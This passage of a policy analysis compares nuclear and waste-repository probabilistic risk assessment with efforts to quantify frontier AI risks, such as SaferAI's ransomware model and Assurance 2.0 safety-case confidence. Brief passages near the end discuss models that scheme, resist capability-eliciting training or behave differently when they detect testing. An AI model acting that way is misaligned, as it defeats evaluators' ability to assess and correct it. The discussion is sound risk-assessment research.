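In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable. It nevertheless supported wider use of PRA. Its staff could use the method to compare designs or rank accidents by importance, but they could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. If they compared the risks of nuclear power with other risks, they had to mention the wide uncertainty and how hard it is to trust estimates far too low for experience to confirm.

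Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water slowly escaped, and operators misled by their instruments shut down needed pumps. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important when most safety work was about large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this finding. WASH-1400 did not contain the exact sequence that occurred, however, and it had studied a different reactor design.

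The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), also known as NUREG-1150, succeeded WASH-1400. It covered five plants and drew on 15 years of further research and operating data. Where data were missing, the analysts used expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probability judgements from specialists. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* describes this procedure as one of the project's major contributions. The NRC also appointed a special committee to review the draft. According to Bartel, the results were similar to those of WASH-1400 but showed the plants to be safer.

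After fifteen years of work, the NRC had better reasons for its ranges, but the ranges were not much narrower. For the frequency of core damage, it reported a 95th percentile between 10 and 100 times the 5th, depending on the plant. The much-criticised range in WASH-1400 was 25-fold.

### How the NRC uses the estimates today

A plant operator who wants to change something in its licence, for instance by testing certain valves less often, can use PRA to show that the change adds little risk. The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a guide for such requests, sets these limits for the increase in core damage frequency:

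| Increase per reactor-year | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release of radiation are ten times lower. Each limit applies to the mean of the propagated distribution, so operators don't have to show that the 95th percentile is below it. The NRC deliberately leaves the boundaries imprecise and examines a request more closely as the result gets nearer to a boundary.

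The mean accounts only for the uncertainty in the model. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides the rest into model uncertainty and completeness uncertainty. Under this guidance, analysts address model uncertainty by checking whether a credible alternative assumption would change the decision. They can weight competing models, as NUREG-1150 did, but they seldom do. They can also adopt a "consensus model", which experts have reviewed and the industry widely uses, and in practice they then no longer have to examine the alternatives.

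Suppose an operator calculates that testing valves less often would add 3 in a million to a total risk of 5 in 100,000, which is within the limits. If another reasonable model of human error put the increase at 2 in 100,000, the operator would have to explain why that model didn't apply, or offset the risk, for example with extra monitoring. The NRC doesn't expect operators to search exhaustively for alternatives. A "reasonable" alternative must have a technical basis at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace. AI developers would often struggle to say which assumptions meet that test.

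Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the model leaves out. If analysts know about a gap, such as earthquakes, they can extend the model or show that even a pessimistic estimate of the missing risk would be small. The NRC relies on safety margins and "defence in depth" (successive layers of protection) to guard against failures nobody has thought of. A plant should be designed so that accidents rarely start, should prevent core damage if one does, should contain the radiation if prevention fails, and should be located where people nearby can shelter or evacuate. An operator has to preserve these layers even if one of them barely reduces the risk estimated in its PRA.

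Some critics think the NRC still gives the numbers too much weight. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* accused it of letting plants cut back on tests and inspections based on incomplete risk assessments, and called for Congress to give the NRC enough money to restore safety margins. The operators had a financial motive to make these cuts, much as drug companies and banks had one to report favourable results.

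### Estimates and the operating record

By one count, the world's reactors had eight core-damage accidents in a little more than 15,000 reactor-years, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years. That is roughly ten times the rate in WASH-1400, which was 1 in 20,000, and five times the 1 in 10,000 that the NRC uses as a limit for a plant's total core-damage rate. If the WASH-1400 rate had been correct, the chance of eight or more accidents would have been about one in a million.

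Defenders of PRA can object that the eight accidents weren't all independent, since a single tsunami caused three of them at Fukushima in 2011. Others, including Chernobyl, involved designs outside the scope of WASH-1400. American commercial reactors have had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one would have been 22%, so the American record is consistent with the estimate, but also with a rate several times higher.

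But counting Fukushima as one accident still leaves six, and at a rate of 1 in 20,000 the chance of six or more would be only about 1 in 8,000. So that rate was almost certainly too low as an average for all the world's reactors, though it may have been right for the American ones. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, quotes Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's conclusion that statistical studies of accidents have "almost universally" found that PRA dramatically underestimates the risk. The dispute is mainly about which reactors belong in the comparison. A regulator has to decide whether a plant's safety features make it different enough from the reactors that failed, and can't settle that from the plant's own PRA if the PRA omits the kind of failure in question.

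No one can test the lowest estimates against experience. The same article reports that the manufacturer Areva claimed each of its EPR reactors would have one core-damage accident per 1.6 million years. If 400 of them were running, we would expect one such accident every 4,000 years.

### A waste repository with a 95% test

The strictest American requirement applies to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico. The Department of Energy buries waste from nuclear weapons work there, in a salt bed about 650 metres underground. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the general standard, 40 CFR 191, and rules for judging whether WIPP meets it, 40 CFR 194. The standard limits how much radioactive material may escape in the 10,000 years after disposal. Each radioactive substance i has a permitted release Lᵢ, and the applicant adds up the expected releases Qᵢ as fractions of these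 limits:

- R = Σ Qᵢ / Lᵢ
- The chance that R exceeds 1 must be below 1 in 10
- The chance that R exceeds 10 must be below 1 in 1,000

The applicant has to give every important uncertain input a distribution and sample from its full range. For each sample, it simulates many possible futures, in which people drill into the repository at different times and places. These simulations produce a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of release. Each curve shows variation due to chance, while the differences between curves show uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

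The EPA also specified how many curves it wanted. The highest had to exceed the 99th percentile of all possible curves with a probability of at least 95%, which requires n samples such that

- 1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ 299

The Department of Energy did 300 runs, in three sets of 100. It then had to show with 95% statistical confidence that the mean curve met both limits.

The 95% in that last test refers only to the error from using a limited number of samples, which the department estimated by comparing its three sets. It isn't the probability that the repository is safe, and it doesn't cover doubts about the repository model. A developer that met a similar test for an AI model would have shown mainly that it had run enough simulations.

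The EPA dealt with the model's form in other ways. It fixed some assumptions that nobody could estimate. For instance, applicants had to assume that drilling would continue at the average rate of the past 100 years and that mining had a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in each century. They could leave out any event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. Independent reviewers had to examine the conceptual models. They initially judged that the model of how gas pressure could blow waste up a borehole was inadequate, but later accepted that its estimates of the waste released were reasonable. The EPA also disputed some of the department's inputs and made it repeat the calculation with different ones. The estimated releases rose but stayed within the limits, and the EPA certified the site in 1998.

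In February 2014 a drum burst underground and released plutonium and americium. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed nitrate salts with an organic cat litter, and the mixture reacted and overheated. Twenty-two workers had traces of contamination, a small amount of radiation reached the surface, and the site received no new waste shipments for just over three years.

The 10,000-year calculation begins after the repository has closed, so the release did not contradict it. Different limits and a separate safety analysis apply while workers are filling the repository. But both analyses rely on accurate descriptions of what is in the drums, and Los Alamos had packed hundreds of other drums in a similar way. Tracy, Dustin and Ewing argued in *Nature* in 2016 that the accident was a reason to re-examine the long-term analysis too, before the department buried weapons plutonium at the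 site. A rule for AI could leave a similar gap if it required a careful probability distribution for the risk after a model is released, but only a brief assessment of the months when the company uses it internally.

### Billion-dollar rules

American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of important new rules. Circular A-4, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), has set out how to do this since 2003. For rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, agencies should provide a "formal quantitative analysis of the relevant uncertainties", which can include Monte Carlo simulation and expert elicitation. They can use simpler methods for rules with smaller effects, so the level of analysis depends partly on the stakes. If scientific uncertainty is too great, they can also present separate scenarios without probabilities.

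OMB doesn't appear to publish a count of how often agencies comply, so the rate is hard to know. OMB staff can send a weak analysis back, but nobody can sue an agency merely for ignoring the circular. Some agencies have done substantial work. The EPA asked 12 experts for distributions of how many deaths cleaner air would prevent, and found more uncertainty than it had been reporting from the standard errors of published studies. The agency that sets fuel economy standards has run Monte Carlo simulations for several rules and cited the circular as the reason.

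There is little sign that these distributions changed decisions. In *On the value of formal assessment of uncertainty in regulatory analysis* (2007), Jaffe and Stavins applied Monte Carlo methods to an EPA rule for diesel engines in construction and farm machinery. The EPA expected annual benefits of about $80 billion by 2030, against costs of about $2 billion. With a gap that large, almost any plausible distribution would have supported the rule. In 2006 the EPA used its experts' distributions to analyse new limits on fine particles in the air, but the Clean Air Act doesn't allow it to consider costs when it sets those limits, so the analysis could inform the public but not legally determine the standard. An AI regulator could avoid that problem by stating in advance which decision the distribution is meant to inform.

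The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the revision and ordered OMB to reinstate the 2003 text, which contains the billion-dollar requirement.

### Does the nuclear example apply to AI?

Advocates of quantitative AI risk models argue that WASH-1400 was useful despite its poor numbers. They say it made assumptions explicit so that others could challenge them, revealed dangers that regulators had neglected, and started decades of improvement.

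The first claim is partly true. Lewis and colleagues observe that the control-rod calculation attracted so much criticism because it was mathematically well defined. Arguments over vaguer judgements tended to end with each side calling the other wrong and neither able to prove it. But they also called the study "inscrutable" because readers found it very difficult to follow any calculation from beginning to end. A proper outside audit required intervention by Congress and a year's work by seven experts. AI developers could similarly publish hundreds of distributions that nobody outside the company could trace to their evidence.

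WASH-1400 drew attention to small leaks, but this didn't require an accurate estimate of the total risk, because analysts only needed to know that some accidents contributed more than others. Lewis and colleagues thought the method could show how accidents develop even without adequate data. In such cases, they wanted analysts to give bounds but otherwise state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify". An AI developer could likewise map the routes to a catastrophe and publish bounds for the steps it understood. That might provide much of the early benefit that nuclear engineers got from PRA, without a distribution for the total risk.

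The improvement was real but slow. The NRC published its first guide to using PRA for licence changes in 1998, 23 years after WASH-1400. Much of the research that filled the gaps began only after the Three Mile Island accident. AI developers release new models every few months, and nobody should plan to learn from an accident that could kill thousands of people.

#### What nuclear engineers had

Nuclear engineers saw valves and pumps fail long before they saw a core melt. Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement for steps that resembled events the experts knew, comparing it to racetrack odds, which closely match the results over time. They were much more cautious about steps with no experience behind them, such as a reactor's pressure vessel rupturing. AI developers have data on some steps, including how often users get past a safeguard, and can repeat a test thousands of times at little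 cost, but they have no comparable record of a model secretly pursuing its own aims.

PRA also offers little help in assessing deliberate attacks. WASH-1400 left out sabotage because its authors could not estimate the probability. Unlike a faulty valve, an attacker looks for the weakest part of a plant and may change methods after reading the safety analysis. The nuclear record therefore offers less support for quantifying uncertainty about AI misuse, one of the main risks that developers assess, than about accidental failures.

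A reactor also stays much the same for decades. The NRC expects each PRA to match the plant as built and operated, and operators can update the same model as they replace parts or gain experience. The NRC's limits mostly concern small changes to plants already designed with large margins and several layers of protection. An AI developer would be using its estimate to justify releasing a new system, often with no earlier approval to compare it with. The closest AI equivalent to a small plant change would be a request to remove one safeguard from a model already in use.

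Finally, the NRC can check what operators send it. It has its own risk models for every operating plant, 67 in all, and employs analysts to run them. Under the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, operators' PRAs must follow an industry standard and pass a peer review, so that NRC staff can concentrate on the key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns. An AI regulator could hire people and write standards well before it had good failure data, and it would need both the people and the standards to tell a careful distribution from an arbitrary one.

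## Can frontier AI risks be given credible distributions?

AI researchers have begun to quantify these risks without a long record of failures. Some build causal models of an attack, from the people who attempt it to the damage they do. Others estimate the probability that a safety case's argument is right. Causal modelling has produced a very wide but usable range for one kind of cybercrime. For catastrophic misuse and misalignment, neither approach has yet produced figures that regulators could safely compare with a limit.

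### A causal model of ransomware

The research organisation SaferAI has published one of the most detailed attempts to give frontier AI risks credible distributions. Murray and colleagues designed the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

SaferAI defined each scenario by its attacker, target and method of attack. It favoured attacks that are already common, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic or unlikely to benefit from AI. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. They steal the companies' data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom.

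The next step was a baseline, the annual damage if AI gave the criminals no real help. SaferAI's most likely values were:

- 10 groups carry out this kind of attack
- Each group makes 200 attempts a year
- 6.4% of attempts succeed
- Each success costs about $815,000, made up of $165,000 in ransom (averaged over victims who pay and those who don't) and $650,000 in recovery costs

That makes 128 successful attacks and roughly $100 million in damage a year.

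Nobody publishes a count of such groups, so SaferAI estimated the number from an assumed 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. It assumed that about a third are groups of the right size, 40% of those attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. In its sources, the share of attacks involving data theft ranged from 30% to 96%, partly because the sources measured different things. SaferAI's range for the number of groups was 1 to 40.

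Data on failed attacks were even harder to find. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for every criminal involved, so it was probably counting individual emails or scans. SaferAI settled on 200 attempts per group per year after making three estimates of its own: about 150 based on how many a group's staff could manage, 350 based on known successes, and 400 if a group needed one ransom a month.

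One check suggests the baseline is about the right size. If all ransomware affiliates earned as much as those in the scenario, they would collect about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. But many other combinations of inputs would have passed the same check.

#### Adding AI

To estimate what AI adds, SaferAI linked most of the inputs to one of two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimated these inputs again, supposing that criminals had an AI able to solve every task up to a certain difficulty. A developer can then test a new model on the benchmarks and look up the corresponding estimates without consulting the experts again.

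Some of the links are weak. Neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation. SaferAI tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, but acknowledged that the two are probably not closely related.

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to make the estimates, and nine agreed. They first worked alone, then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. In each round, every expert had to estimate ten inputs at five levels of difficulty, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. This was so much work that they covered only the ransomware scenario described above.

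For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity experts and asked it to answer as each one. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, and its published table of results for that scenario comes from them. The estimates of annual damage, after 100,000 Monte Carlo draws, were:

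| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark results as of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is almost 200 times the bottom. When SaferAI compared means, the risk was higher with AI, even though the range's most likely value is nearly the same as the baseline. SaferAI got the baseline figure by multiplying best guesses, which can give a result far below the mean.

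Even a 200-fold range can be narrow enough for some decisions. If a regulator's limit for this kind of crime were $10 billion a year, the estimate would be comfortably below it, but the estimate would be almost no help if the limit were $100 million. The figures assume that every group in the scenario has unrestricted use of the AI. A developer would still have to work out how much harm one more model adds when criminals can already use others.

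#### Simulated and human experts

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared directly. For probabilities, such as the chance of getting into a network, the simulated experts' answers were within 6% of the human experts' on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. Because these differences compound, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts were also less uncertain. A table based on the nine human experts would therefore probably show higher figures and wider ranges.

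The specialists are not a perfect standard either. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. SaferAI also checked whether experts expressed more uncertainty when they disagreed with the group, as they might if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. SaferAI can't tell whose estimates were best, because no data directly link benchmark scores to criminals' success.

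In two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of 2025 reduced the risk. One reason they gave is that AI tools can mislead attackers or slow them down. SaferAI suspects a second cause, which is that they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, it uses the PERT distribution, which has this mean:

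- Mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

Suppose the baseline for a ransom has a minimum of $1 million, a most likely value of $10 million and a maximum of $100 million, giving a mean of $23.5 million. A simulated expert estimates that AI would raise the most likely value to $12 million, but gives a range of only $5 million to $20 million. The mean falls to $12.2 million, although the expert predicted larger ransoms. A regulator who only checked that every input had a distribution would miss this mistake.

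SaferAI doesn't model improvements in companies' defences, and it assumes that criminals can get around the AI developer's safeguards. Its scenarios are also too narrow to add up to the total risk from cyberattacks, which someone deciding on a release would want to know. SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions, but thinks they can help people compare risks and set priorities.

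### Biological attacks and misalignment

Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has tried to do something similar for biological weapons, partly with John Halstead. In 2025, they examined what a given test result would mean for the risk of a catastrophe. In one example that Murray and colleagues describe, AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The question is how much this raises the probability that a lone terrorist starts an epidemic.

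An example with invented numbers shows why the answer is so uncertain:

- 10 million people have the relevant education
- AI enables 10% of them, or 1 million, to make the virus
- Each of these has a 1 in 100 million chance per year of trying to release it
- 20% of attempts cause an epidemic

The additional risk is 0.2% a year. If the chance of trying were 1 in 10 million, the risk would be 2%. An uplift study can measure the 10%, at least roughly, but it can't measure how many people would want to start an epidemic. Even a perfect test of the AI model would leave this tenfold uncertainty.

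Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the baseline. But if no such epidemic had occurred in 50 years, the rule for clean records (3/n) would show only that the annual rate was probably below 6%. That limit would also apply only while few people could make the virus.

Misalignment risk is even harder to quantify. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control over AI, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. The method starts from the harm people cause without AI and estimates how much AI adds, but for misaligned AI that starting point is zero. SaferAI has the same problem with cyberattacks that nobody carries out yet. If there are no attackers, an expert can't say that AI would double their number and has to give an absolute figure instead. Anthropic's equations of August 2026, which are written in words, could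 provide the structure for a model of misalignment risk, but modellers would have to choose most of the numbers by judgement.

### The probability that a safety argument holds

A developer who can't model the harm can still estimate how likely its safety case is to be right. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases, includes a way to calculate this. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) describes three layers of assessment. Assessors first check that the conclusion follows from the claims and that the evidence supports them. They then search for "defeaters", reasons why part of the argument may be wrong. The developer has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Once every defeater has been dealt with, assessors estimate the probability that each claim is true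 and combine these estimates into a figure for the main claim.

The result measures belief in a claim, not the risk itself. A developer might be 80% confident that its model's risk is below 1 in a million. The other 20% covers risks as different as 2 in a million and 1 in 10, and the confidence figure doesn't distinguish between them.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett and colleagues, tried the method on a safety case claiming that an AI system lacks the ability to add unacceptably to cyber risk. One part of the argument deals with new types of attack that nobody could test for in advance. It claims that the developer would detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this, and Barrett and colleagues gave them illustrative probabilities:

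| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five more days | 81% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day if the safety case no longer holds | 56% |

All three have to be true. Multiplying the probabilities gives 22% confidence that the developer would meet the seven-day limit. A more cautious calculation adds up the doubts (52%, 19% and 44%). They come to more than 100%, so the lower limit on confidence in the main claim is zero, however the claims depend on one another.

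Each of the three figures combines two estimates, one for the evidence and one for an assumption (for example, that a drill resembles a real emergency). A seventh estimate covers the assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay. For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven estimates would have to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think developers would find it very hard to reach that level for claims about the future, and the seven-day claim was only a small part of the whole safety case.

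#### The doubts that remained

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to get such estimates. They created a panel of 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, and assigned them 40 professional roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered each question, received a summary of the others' answers and answered again, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's users, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

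The panel then estimated how likely eight doubts about the cyber safety case were to prove justified. These are four of them:

| Doubt | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Criminals' own datasets make the developer's tests misleading | 73% |
| Serious attacks may never become public | 69% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% |
| The model schemes and resists the training meant to reveal its abilities | 19% |

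When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the answers had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the panel's answers are consistent, but they could still be wrong. Success at forecasting public events is also weak evidence that the panel can predict what an AI company would do in an emergency.

If the eight doubts were independent, the chance that none of them was justified would be about 1 in 3,700. This figure doesn't describe any real system, because Barrett and colleagues expected developers to deal with most of these doubts as they improved the case. But under Assurance 2.0, even one unresolved doubt, or "defeater", leaves the main claim unsupported. The 22% would then be meaningless, and the developer would have to resolve the doubt before calculating anything.

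### Do the calculations make sense?

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA studied 12 proposed methods of calculating confidence in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). The proposals usually included an example with a plausible answer, but no controlled experiment or historical study. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

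Averaging confidence across hazards can hide missing evidence. Suppose a safety case covers ten equally weighted hazards. The developer is 99% confident that it has controlled nine of them and has no evidence about the tenth, which counts as 0%. The average confidence is 89%. If the developer divides the first nine hazards into 99 smaller ones, weighted equally and still with 99% confidence in each, the average rises to 98%. The system is no safer, and the developer still has no evidence about the remaining hazard.

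Multiplication has the opposite fault, because it makes a developer's case seem weaker when the developer examines the hazards more closely. For the nine well-controlled hazards alone, it gives 0.99⁹, or 91%. After the developer divides them into 99, it gives 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%.

Many people who work with safety cases share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues summarise interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single reliable number.

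#### What changed in the newer method

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidence or adding doubts as a general rule. Both calculations gave very low results for almost any large argument and took little account of its structure. Their new method uses different formulas depending on how the claims support the conclusion. In their example, an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in three claims:

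| How the claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| All must be true, and each makes the next more likely | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the problem | 85% |
| All remove the same doubts | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently | 99.7% |

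(The third row uses conditional probabilities of 89% and 95% for the second and third claims.)

The remaining doubt is 45% in the first row and 0.3% in the last, a 150-fold difference. The choice of row is a structural assumption, and an AI developer could easily choose one that is too favourable. For instance, it might treat capability tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models as independent, although a model with strong covert abilities could defeat all three.

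Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the seven-day example and again got 22%. Multiplying the original estimates was correct because they already accounted for each step's dependence on the one before. The figure was low because the claims were weak, which a better formula couldn't fix.

The new method still uses a weighted average when each claim covers a different hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect it. Assessors check the logic and evidence first, so a case with no evidence about one hazard would fail before anyone calculated an average. But a case with weak evidence about one hazard might pass. If confidence was 99% for nine hazards and 60% for the tenth, the equally weighted average would be about 95%, and a board that saw only this figure wouldn't know that one hazard had a 40% chance of being out of control.

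In another of their examples, a second check lowers confidence even though it finds nothing wrong, which shouldn't happen. Testing makes an assessor 95% confident that some software contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code makes the assessor 90% confident of the same thing. If the two methods are independent, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. But the assessor is only 90% sure that the methods are different enough, and multiplying by this figure reduces confidence to 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude only that the second check "adds little" in this situation.

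For arguments with complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian belief networks, which represent how one uncertain claim affects another. In their example, a faulty program would pass its tests 33% of the time, largely because the procedure for judging the test results is unreliable. Passing the tests raises the probability that a program is correct to 99.5%, but the network's assumptions already put it at 98.5% before any testing. They say they plucked the numbers "from the air". Even so, the network shows how little the tests contribute and which part of the process to improve. An AI developer could similarly learn from a rough model that a test it favours hardly affects the conclusion.

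#### When numbers help

Bloomfield and Rushby give one historical example in favor of quantifying uncertainty and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American decision-makers interpreted the words "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers worried that its rubber seals would not work in the cold. They expressed this concern in words, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

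They find numbers most useful for deciding how much evidence is enough for systems that pose different levels of risk. The standard for aircraft software, for instance, has five levels and requires less work for the less critical ones. In earlier writing, which Barrett and colleagues cite, Bloomfield and Rushby advised assessors to use these probabilities mainly for less critical systems and for comparing arguments with one another. A regulator who wanted an absolute probability that a catastrophic AI risk was acceptable would be using the method in the way its developers trusted least.

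### Why AI evidence is hard to turn into likelihoods

Both approaches depend on estimates for individual steps or claims, and the evidence for these is often poor. Criminals seldom reveal failed attacks, and companies often conceal successful ones. Murray and colleagues found few data on actual harm directly attributable to AI, so they had little to check their models against.

The available data also go out of date quickly. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55%. Incident records from the previous two or three years therefore mostly describe criminals who had much weaker AI or none. A careful round of expert estimates takes weeks or months, so a developer could finish assessing one model just as it was ready to release the next.

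SaferAI's link between benchmark scores and risk is a sensible response, since experts estimate the risk from future levels of ability in advance. But it works only until models solve the whole benchmark. After that, a slightly better model and a much better one get the same score, and the developer has no risk estimate for either. SaferAI would have to find harder tests and ask the experts again.

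A model may behave differently when it detects signs of testing, in which case even a long run of tests without failures provides little evidence about real use. An analyst can include this possibility in a distribution, but has to choose its probability by judgement. If the analyst leaves it out, the range will narrow with every additional test, even if the tests don't show how the model behaves outside them.

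### Should policy rely on such numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They say forecasters have no similar past events to count and no well-tested theory of AI that could provide an estimate, as physics does for asteroid impacts. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too weak a basis for restrictive policies that many people reject.

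Judgements also differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong records gave a median of 0.38%. The two groups' estimates did not converge despite months of discussion.

A forecaster's record on other questions can't show which group is right, because errors about rare events barely affect ordinary scores. Suppose one person gives each of 100 possible disasters a probability of 1%, another gives each 0.01%, and none of them happens. On the usual scale, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25, the first person scores 0.0001 and the second even less, so both look almost perfect though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

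In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be useful under many views of the future. They emphasise resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself.

Proponents of quantification usually reply that describing a risk in words still involves judging its size, since a company that releases a model because the risk is "low" has already acted on some rough figure. SaferAI adds that publishing even uncertain numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

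This is a good argument against verbal labels, but it only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. They would not want policy to depend on an unsupported label either, and a government can require better security or incident reporting without agreeing on the probability of extinction. A company about to release a model can't avoid the question as easily, because even after adding safeguards or limiting the release, it has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

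Their objection also applies much less to some AI risks than to others. Cybercrime has past cases, even if the records are incomplete, and SaferAI was able to compare its baseline with actual ransom payments. It could repeat the comparison in a few years to see whether AI had raised the damage as much as the experts expected. For an engineered epidemic, researchers can measure some of the steps, but not how many people would attempt one. For a model that secretly works against its developer, the most important probabilities would all be judgements, and several years without a catastrophe would hardly test them.

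## What form could an obligation take?

A rule about uncertainty can require more analysis where the evidence is better, so it doesn't have to treat ransomware and misalignment alike. Whoever writes the rule also has to decide who does the analysis, who checks it and which result would stop a release.

### What a rule has to settle

A regulator could start with risks that have past cases, such as cybercrime, and add others as methods improve. But a developer could then look safe because most of its risk is left out of the calculation. To partly address this, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest making the limit stricter when an assessment considers fewer scenarios. A developer that had modelled four attack routes would have to meet a lower risk limit than one that had modelled twenty.

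A model's abilities and the way its developer releases it are probably better criteria for deciding which developers to cover than company size, although size is the simplest. A small company can publish the weights of a dangerous model. Raman and colleagues point out that a developer can't make published weights unavailable again, although it can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers.

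Someone also has to choose the distributions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom thought that developers should build at least the basic risk models and that outside evaluators should then test, dispute or extend them with independent information. A regulator could go further and publish a default range for each common input, which a developer could narrow only by supplying evidence.

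For structural uncertainty, a rule could require one averaged result or separate scenarios. The workshop participants nearly agreed that the field needs several models of each risk. Two models may give different estimates of the annual damage but identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most, and a developer can act on that result. To compare companies, a regulator would have to name some scenarios that all of them must run, since each company would otherwise choose its own. Even then, Jackson, Raman and colleagues warn that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help a developer choose between safeguards, but it can't show that the total risk is below a limit.

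The workshop's experts didn't want the same organisation to sell services to a developer and later audit it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as a topic for research. Random assignment would stop a developer from hiring the reviewer likely to be most lenient. The reviewers would also need a working copy of the risk model, as NICE's review groups have.

### Which statistic decides?

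Take three possible rules for a limit T on the annual risk:

- The mean must be below T
- The 95th percentile must be below T
- The chance that the risk exceeds T must be below a set figure

The last two are the same rule if the set figure is 5%, so the example below uses 20%. For a lognormal distribution with median m, whose logarithm has standard deviation s, a developer passes if

- m × exp(s²/2) < T, under the mean rule
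- m × exp(1.645s) < T, under the 95th percentile rule
- m × exp(0.842s) < T, under the 20% rule

The table shows how many times lower than the limit the median has to be.

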